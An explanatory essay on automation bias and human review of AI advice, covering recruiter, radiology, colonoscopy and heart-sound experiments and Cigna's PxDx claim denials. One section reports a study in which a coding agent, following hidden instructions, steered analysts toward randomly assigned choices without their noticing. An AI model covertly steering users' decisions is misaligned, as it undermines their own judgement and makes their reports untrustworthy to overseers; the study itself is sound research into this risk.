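Here *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the error rate, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* is the cost to the reviewer of an uncaught error, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose *d* is 60%, *L* is the equivalent of $500 in blame and rework, and *c* is $4 worth of time.

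| Believed error rate | Expected benefit of a check | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 | $4 | Yes |
| 2% | $6 | $4 | Yes |
| 1% | $3 | $4 | No |
| 0.5% | $1.50 | $4 | No |

The break-even error rate is 4 / (0.6 × 500), or about 1.3%. If a reviewer updates their beliefs as in the previous example, their estimate of the error rate reaches this level after 73 cases in a row without a noticed error. If the true error rate is 2%, checking is still worthwhile, but with a 60% catch rate, about two reviewers in five will notice no errors in their first 73 cases. They then stop checking, so they have little chance of finding out that they were wrong to stop.

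The reviewer's stake can also be much smaller than the harm. If a wrongly refused claim costs the claimant $5,000, a check is worth more than $4 to the claimant whenever the error rate is above 0.13%. Between 0.13% and 1.3%, the reviewer loses by checking even though the claimant stands to gain more than the check costs. A reviewer who stops checking at these rates needn't be lazy or biased. The employer may do a similar calculation when deciding whether to pay for a reviewer at all.

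The model leaves out an important benefit of checking because it treats each error as separate, when consistent errors recur. Finding one wrongly refused claim also protects the next hundred claimants if it leads somebody to fix the cause. At an error rate of 1%, a check that was worth $3 would be worth $9 if each discovery prevented two more errors of the same size. Whether the reviewer benefits depends on whether the employer notices and rewards the discovery.

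In the early 2000s, the human-factors psychologist Neville Moray objected to the idea of complacency on the grounds that even sensible checking will miss some errors. An operator with many instruments cannot watch all of them at once, and should look at the reliable ones less often. Suppose a fault shows on a dial for two minutes, and the best schedule is to look at that dial every ten minutes. An operator who follows this schedule will miss the fault four times out of five. Moray argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only for looking less often than the best schedule requires.

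A low detection rate doesn't show whether people looked too seldom. This is a good objection to many claims about complacency, including some based on the 1993 experiment, in which Parasuraman and colleagues reported how many failures people detected. Their participants also had to keep steering, and may have been right to give that priority. Still, an organisation that relies on reviewers to catch errors has the same problem whether they miss them through complacency or sensible use of their time.

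Moray's argument also shows why people can check a sample of cases rather than all or none. In the earlier example of an insurer with 50 extra wrong decisions a day, reviewers who checked a random 5% of cases and caught 60% of the errors in them would find one or two of the extra errors every day. They would miss nearly all the others, but they could discover the pattern within weeks if they recorded what they found.

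### Less effort with a better aid

If people check less when they think errors are rare, a more accurate aid could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua modeled this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, then tested it on professional recruiters.

In the mathematical model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* represents how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the score is meaningless, and the larger *a* gets, the more informative the score becomes. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is:

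P(good | s) = sᵃ⁻¹ / [sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can accept the AI's view or investigate. Investigating always gives the right answer, but it reduces the payoff by a fraction *C* of the value of a correct decision. It is worthwhile only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because outside that range the AI is probably right anyway.

A more precise AI can make a recruiter's decision less accurate, as in the case of a candidate with a score of 0.8 and an investigation cost of 0.1. With an AI of precision 2, the candidate has an 80% chance of being good. That is below the 90% threshold for accepting without investigating, so the recruiter investigates and gets the right answer. With an AI of precision 3, the chance is 94%, so the recruiter accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong 6% of the time.

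In this model, accuracy is a U-shaped function of the AI's quality. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always investigates, and perfect again when the AI is perfect. In between, recruiters sometimes accept wrong answers. The result for a useless AI depends on the assumption that investigating never fails, which Dell'Acqua made for simplicity. In the example, the better AI leads to extra mistakes that hurt the employer, but the recruiter isn't worse off. Accepting a candidate who is 94% likely to be good is worth 0.94 to the recruiter, while a certain answer is worth only 0.9 after subtracting the effort of investigating, valued at 0.1.

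For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. Real hiring decisions seldom have a known right answer, so the applications came from an international survey of adults that included a mathematics test. The recruiters had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone, so Dell'Acqua could compare their choices with the test scores. Each recruiter worked either without recommendations or with those of a perfect, high-performing or lower-performing AI, and knew which kind they had.

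Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with a lower-quality AI. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time and effort on each application, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they went along. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

The experiment assigned AIs to recruiters at random, so it is strong evidence that people make less effort with a better aid. The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret, because a recruiter who simply copied the perfect AI would have made no mistakes. Any mistakes in that group came from overruling it. Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters' habit of thinking for themselves helped them with the weaker AI but hurt them with the perfect one. The harm came from too much independence, not from inattention. Collins (2024),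 in *Human-AI collaboration*, therefore asks whether it may be better for the human to be asleep at the wheel.

Collins also quotes a popular account by the writer Ethan Mollick, in which recruiters with good AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". Dell'Acqua's experiment supports the claim about effort, but it measured time, effort and accuracy while recruiters had the AI's help. To show that they became less able to judge candidates on their own, researchers would have to test them without the AI.

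### Skills that fade without practice

In a classic 1983 paper, Bainbridge argued that operators who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it and lose the working knowledge they need to diagnose faults. Yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally. She also warned that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have that experience.

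Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. They argue that using agents for extended periods weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. For example, they describe experienced software developers who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, and who grow distant from code they are supposed to review. The paper gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill but doesn't measure one. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence is users' own reports.

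The most direct measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. An AI aid can draw a box around suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor works, which appears to help doctors find more adenomas. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors with the aid found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

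In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for the 19 experienced doctors involved. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

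If the aid caused this drop, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But the study was observational, so other differences between the two periods, such as the patients or the season, may have contributed. Rosenbluth notes in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* that the doctors performed about twice as many colonoscopies after the aid arrived, counting those done with its help, and so may have paid less attention to each one. If so, a lighter workload would restore their performance, and practising without the aid would not be the right remedy.

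Experts also disagree about how a skill could fade so fast in doctors who had practiced for an average of about 27 years. Rosenbluth mentions a small eye-tracking study in which doctors who used an aid looked less at the edges of the image, which suggests a change of habit. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, suggests that doctors may lose the mental stamina for careful searching. Either change might be easier to reverse than a real loss of knowledge, but the Polish study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

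A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such drop. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI aid, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

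| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the aid. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the aid than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues planned the study in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases, so it is better suited to this question than a comparison of past records. But it had no group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over its three and a half years could have hidden an effect.

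The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors has a wide margin of error. The true rate after AI could be from about 23% to 31%, which allows for a fall of up to five points. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, although much of the benefit in the randomised trial came from small adenomas. If doctors come to rely on the aid mainly for small growths, this measure could miss the decline. The aid also had no detectable effect for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much.

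Trainees who learn with an AI aid might never acquire the skill themselves, a risk that Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calls "never-skilling". The little evidence available suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI aid later did better unaided than doctors who had trained without one. An aid that points at a growth may teach a beginner what to look for. However, the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

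How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on what the doctor is there to do. If the aid is always available and finds more adenomas than doctors did alone, patients may still be better off. Robert Wachter, who chairs the medicine department at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, and nobody minds. But doctors are supposed to notice when an AI aid goes wrong, for example because the lighting in the room has changed, and nobody expects them to do that for a stethoscope. Rosenbluth reports that Ahmad worries doctors who have lost the skill will be unable to notice the aid's errors.

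## How people respond when the system's advice is wrong

A reviewer can also examine a case with the contrary evidence in view and still accept the system's wrong answer. Researchers usually study this by including deliberate errors in the advice and counting how many people follow them. The size of the effect depends on whether wrong advice is compared with correct advice or with no advice. Suppose radiologists classify 70% of images correctly on their own, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 40 points lower than with correct advice but only 30 points lower than with no advice, because the other ten points are the benefit of correct advice. In several well-known experiments, researchers compared wrong advice only with correct advice.

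### Radiologists and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The system was simulated, as Sánchez notes. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

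| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers and 71% for the very experienced across the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the inexperienced readers did worse than the system alone, because they rejected some of its correct suggestions and accepted most of its wrong ones.

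Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the system, so the experiment can't show how much worse wrong suggestions are than no suggestions. The figures also don't show exactly how many radiologists followed the wrong suggestions, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

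The 2023 pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* compared how the same radiologists read chest X-rays for lung cancer with and without AI. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported that an image was normal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the experiment presented the AI's results. False positives rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

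The unaided readings show that, without the wrong advice, the radiologists would have avoided nearly all of the misses but would still have raised more than half of the false alarms. Their unaided false-positive rate of 51.4% is very high, which suggests that the images were difficult or that the radiologists called more of them abnormal than they would have in a clinic.

Wrong advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Such a radiologist would still appear to examine the whole image normally, so knowing that a doctor opened and studied an image doesn't tell a hospital whether the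 doctor checked the part that mattered.

### Physicians who had learned to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included critical evaluation of their output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference materials and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

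Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

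The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to automation bias. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial couldn't test whether the course helped because all 44 participants had taken it. It also couldn't test whether they would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it.

### Whether the effect is specific to automation

Qazi and colleagues compared the effects of wrong and correct advice from ChatGPT. Zwaan and colleagues replied that wrong information from any source can mislead doctors. A misleading referral letter from a colleague, for example, may also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The trial couldn't test this objection because all the advice it compared came from ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice and vary only who it appears to come from.

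*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine responded to diagnostic advice. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and a short history. Every case came with written findings and a suggested diagnosis, which were wrong in two of the eight. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the experiment's versions attributed it to "CHEST-AI", a model that supposedly performed as well as experts, and half to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist with the same record.

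Both groups of physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, and its stated source made no significant difference to their accuracy. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as often as advice they thought came from Dr. Johnson.

This supports Zwaan and colleagues. The explanation may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, which psychologists described long before AI advisers existed. Gaube and colleagues suggest that participants settled on the suggested diagnosis and then looked for features that fitted it. If so, "automation bias" is a somewhat misleading name for what happened in these experiments. Encouraging doctors to distrust AI may then achieve little, since these radiologists already thought less of the AI's advice but still followed it.

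The experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, which was too short for participants to build up the trust that comes from months of using a reliable system. The scoring was also generous. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's alternative was wrong too.

Automated advice can cause more harm than a colleague's, even if people respond to mistakes from both in the same way. Physicians typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and they can question the answer. An automated system can attach its advice to every case before the physician has seen it. A colleague who tends to miss one type of fracture misleads only the people who ask, while a model with the same weakness can mislead doctors in every hospital that uses it.

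### A system that gradually stopped working

In the experiments described so far, the share of wrong advice was fixed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied something closer to a fault in a working system. Their 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors) classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

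The researchers had set the AI's answers in advance. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording than the sound, as an additional sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants accepted its wrong advice 42% of the time. Anyone who had noticed that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

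Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Half of the participants (24 people) had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. This did not improve their final accuracy, but it let the researchers measure their unaided accuracy, which did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, accuracy was lower with the AI than without it.

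A short calculation explains how help can make people worse. In a task with two possible answers, let *h* be a person's unaided accuracy, *a* the system's accuracy, and *s* the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Switching corrects a mistake if the system is right and the person is wrong, and creates a mistake if it is the other way round. The first situation is more common than the second by exactly *a* − *h*, because the cases that both get right cancel out. If the person switches equally often in both situations, then:

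accuracy with advice = *h* + *s* × (*a* − *h*)

The result always lies between the person's accuracy and the system's, so advice from a more accurate system raises the person's accuracy and advice from a less accurate one lowers it. The table applies the formula to an invented listener who is right 75% of the time without advice and switches to the system's answer in 30% of disagreements.

| System's accuracy | Listener's accuracy with advice | Change from 75% |
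|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.5% | +4.5 points |
| 60% | 70.5% | −4.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |
| 0% | 52.5% | −22.5 points |

The experiment produced a similar pattern. After the first block, people using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people working alone. Participants reduced the damage by rejecting many of the wrong recommendations. To avoid it entirely, they would have needed to stop switching to the AI's answers once it became less accurate than they were, or to switch more selectively.

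Switching was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose the hypothetical listener believes that the system is 96% accurate and that its mistakes are unrelated to the listener's own. The listener is wrong and the system right in 0.25 × 0.96 = 24% of cases, while the listener is right and the system wrong in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3%. When the two disagree, the system should be right 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on an accuracy figure that is out of date.

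For a listener who doesn't have the correct answers, the main clue that the accuracy figure is out of date is how often the system disagrees with them. In this example, they should expect about 2.7 disagreements in ten recordings if the system is 96% accurate. If its accuracy dropped to 60%, they would get about 4.5, which is hard to tell from bad luck in so few recordings. At 0% they would get 7.5, which is much more noticeable, but a listener can also take it as a sign that they have started making mistakes themselves.

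Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice became less confident in their initial classifications, although their accuracy did not fall. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement before they questioned the system.

The malfunction in this experiment was much faster and more severe than most real ones would be. That makes the low detection rate more worrying, because a smaller fault gives weaker clues. If the accuracy of the invented listener's system fell from 90% to 89.5%, the share of disagreements would rise only from 30% to 30.25%. No individual doctor could notice such a change, however attentive. But real doctors also have information such as symptoms and blood pressure, while the participants had only the recording and a few basic facts.

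The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, and the mismatched picture appeared only in the last one, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the AI's errors. Many participants were students, but adjusting for work experience did not change the conclusions.

### Choices with no single right answer

Much professional work consists of choices that can't be checked against an answer key. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such choices with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, which means estimating what effect something has had. The analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers in a fictional cooperative. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published the study. The cooperative wanted to extend the programme to all its farms if the programme raised productivity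 by around 3% to 4%, and otherwise to end it.

The analysis involved four choices that affect the result, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation:

- measuring crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs
- comparing farms' productivity after adjusting for other differences between them, or comparing how much it changed over time
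- covering all member farms, or only those enrolled in the programme
- giving more weight to farms that produce more, or counting every farm equally

A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

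The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This is consistent with the agent's preference determining 72% of the choices and the analysts making the other 28% independently, since half of those would match it by chance (72% + 14% = 86%).

None of these choices was an error, so the 86% measures deference and isn't comparable to the share of people who accept a wrong diagnosis. Deference can be reasonable when two options are equally good. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, says that in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and that in 77% the agent gave its view first, so many analysts may not have had an opinion to give up.

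When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. The agent's arguments may have given some of them good reasons to switch. But a coin flip decided which side the agent argued for, so it could just as easily have argued for the other, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

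The agent's direct push towards extending or ending the programme had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. However, its preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations correctly, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a manager could check the finished report and find no mistakes even though its conclusion had been largely decided by chance.

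The analysts' explanations would not have revealed this. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) said the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and none suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Turner points out that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

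The analysts also benefited from the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis with somewhat arbitrary assumptions to one with a serious mistake in the code.

The setting may have exaggerated the analysts' deference. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis, and the researchers had instructed the agent to favor particular options. The researchers also registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But in a separate check, an agent without assigned preferences still favored particular options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use such an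 agent, its defaults could make their reports agree, and readers might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

### Who accepts wrong advice

Expertise made people less susceptible to wrong advice in some studies, but not all. It reduced the effect of wrong suggestions about mammograms. In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the published figures imply that radiologists went along with the wrong diagnosis in about 50% of cases and the other physicians in about 62%. Among the 50 analysts, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Experts may have less of an advantage when there is no mistake to recognise.

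How people work with a system may matter as much as what they know. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. An employer who judged them by how much they finished would have favoured the people who checked least.

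Gaube and colleagues also reported large differences between individual radiologists. About 28% gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice both times. These results are close to what chance alone would produce. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. With only two cases per person, the results are weak evidence that some radiologists are more gullible than others. A hospital that wanted to find its most reliable reviewers would have to test each of them on many more errors.

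The effort of making a correction can also affect how many errors people report. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the suggestions they marked as wrong did less checking and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, because having to make corrections adds to the effort of each check. Participants' attitude to AI was the best predictor of their accuracy, with sceptical people finding more errors and people who favoured automation accepting more.

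Nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured about the physicians in the X-ray experiment, including their attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice. Attitude may have mattered more among the annotators because they could see the errors if they looked, so sceptics who looked harder found more of them. A sceptical doctor who looks harder at a difficult X-ray may still be no better able to tell which answer is right.

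In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. They had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure did not increase how often experts replaced a right estimate with a wrong one when using the AI, but it made those errors larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their own first estimates, relied on the AI less.

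Military training might also make a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, chosen to be similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched the algorithm's trustworthiness.

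The training may not have caused the difference. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, they all came from one country, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They also answered in May 2025, after the public survey, and people's familiarity with AI may have changed in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it did, and they warn against teaching people simply to resist the machine. By their account, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected a correct identification of the plane as civilian.

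### From experiments to everyday use

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it would be in most systems worth using. It accompanied a quarter of the cases in the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and half of the heart recordings. In the ChatGPT trial, the group that received planted errors had them in half of its cases. Researchers need many errors because each participant can assess only a limited number of cases. But how often the system is wrong largely determines whether people do better or worse with it overall.

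For example, the invented radiologists from the start of this section are right 70% of the time without advice, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, their overall accuracy with advice is (1 − *e*) × 80% + *e* × 40%.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with advice | Change from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | −10.0 points |
| 30% | 68.0% | −2.0 points |
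| 25% | 70.0% | None |
| 3% | 78.8% | +8.8 points |

The radiologists are equally susceptible to wrong advice in every row, yet the system makes their work worse in one setting and better in another. Large effects in experiments with planted errors are therefore compatible with better average performance in studies of real systems. For example, the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues changed 23 right answers to wrong ones with a language model's help, but their overall rise in accuracy implies that they also changed about 110 wrong answers to right ones, nearly five for each new mistake.

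The pathology experiment used a real AI that made its own errors, and it also found that experts did better with help on average. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 7% of all the assessments that experts made with the AI. This figure is not comparable with the much larger effects in the mammography experiment, because the total includes assessments where the AI's advice was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. If the expert was initially right and the AI wrong in, say, 28% of assessments, the AI would have overturned a quarter of the judgements it could have overturned.

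Some of that 7% may not be due to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, so an expert who estimated 26% at first and 24% two weeks later could go from right to wrong through ordinary variation. A group that did the task twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Average effects in other studies also appear smaller than the effect in the mammography experiment. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis which found that wrong decision support makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. A doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases when working alone would be wrong in about 25% when given wrong advice.

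The artificial conditions could bias the results in either direction. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 experiment, notes that its participants knew their answers would not affect a real patient, so they may have relied on the advice differently than they would in a clinic. There, they might be more careful, but they might also be tired, interrupted or in a hurry. Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones, as the experiments on visual search found. People who accept half of the wrong advice when a quarter of all the advice is wrong may accept more than half when only 1% is wrong.

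Average accuracy is also a poor guide to results for the people affected by a consistent error. Suppose the system in the invented radiology example is always wrong about a rare type of tumour that makes up 2% of cases, and right about everything else. The radiologists' overall accuracy rises from 70% without the system to 79.2% with it, so a hospital that compared the two figures would have good reason to keep it. But for patients with the rare tumour, accuracy falls from 70% to 40%.

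## Why human review often becomes mere approval

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, participants could examine each case and reject the system's suggestion. Reviewers at work often have less freedom, because their employer decides how much time they have, what they see, whether they may overrule the system and what happens to them if they do. This can lead to nominal review, in which a person signs off without examining the case in a way that could change the outcome. Even a reviewer with no automation bias will do this if the job allows nothing more.

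To correct an error, a reviewer needs time to examine the case, evidence that doesn't come from the system, and authority to overrule it. The reviewer must also be willing to use that authority, which depends on the consequences of doing so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives a similar list in its September 2025 paper on human oversight. It takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues (a means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override and suitable intentions) and adds that organisations must allow enough time.

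To catch an error, a reviewer needs enough time, evidence that reveals the error, permission to overrule the system, and willingness to do so. The chances of meeting these conditions multiply. If each is met in 80% of the cases where the previous ones are met, the reviewer catches 0.8⁴, or 41%, of errors. Perfecting any one condition, for example by giving every reviewer unlimited time, raises the catch rate only to 51%. If any condition is never met, the catch rate is zero.

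### Time per case

An insurance clerk who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. A thorough check can take about as long as doing the work by hand. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the people asked to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results, but later decided that checking only some of the tests was more realistic. An employer who bought a system to save time has little reason to pay people to redo all of its work.

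In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays the claim. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

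Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but at five minutes each it would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials also limits how long the reviews could have taken. According to an internal spreadsheet, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have averaged about ten seconds per claim. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the spreadsheet's figures, which former Cigna doctors said were total denials.

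Cigna (2023) replied publicly that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors and that the software only matches codes and does not use artificial intelligence. Cigna also said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of claims automatically and takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna adds that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

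That list doesn't include the patient's medical records. A doctor who looks only at the codes and the policy can confirm that they don't match, but the software has already found that. This check may be enough if the policy is sound and the codes describe the patient correctly, but it can't reveal that somebody entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test.

Customers sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim reviewed through PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd let others proceed with claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The plaintiffs say their plans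 promised a decision by a medical director. According to Courthouse News, Drozd wrote that a process in which "a medical director pushes the button" and does no more conflicts with the plan's plain language.

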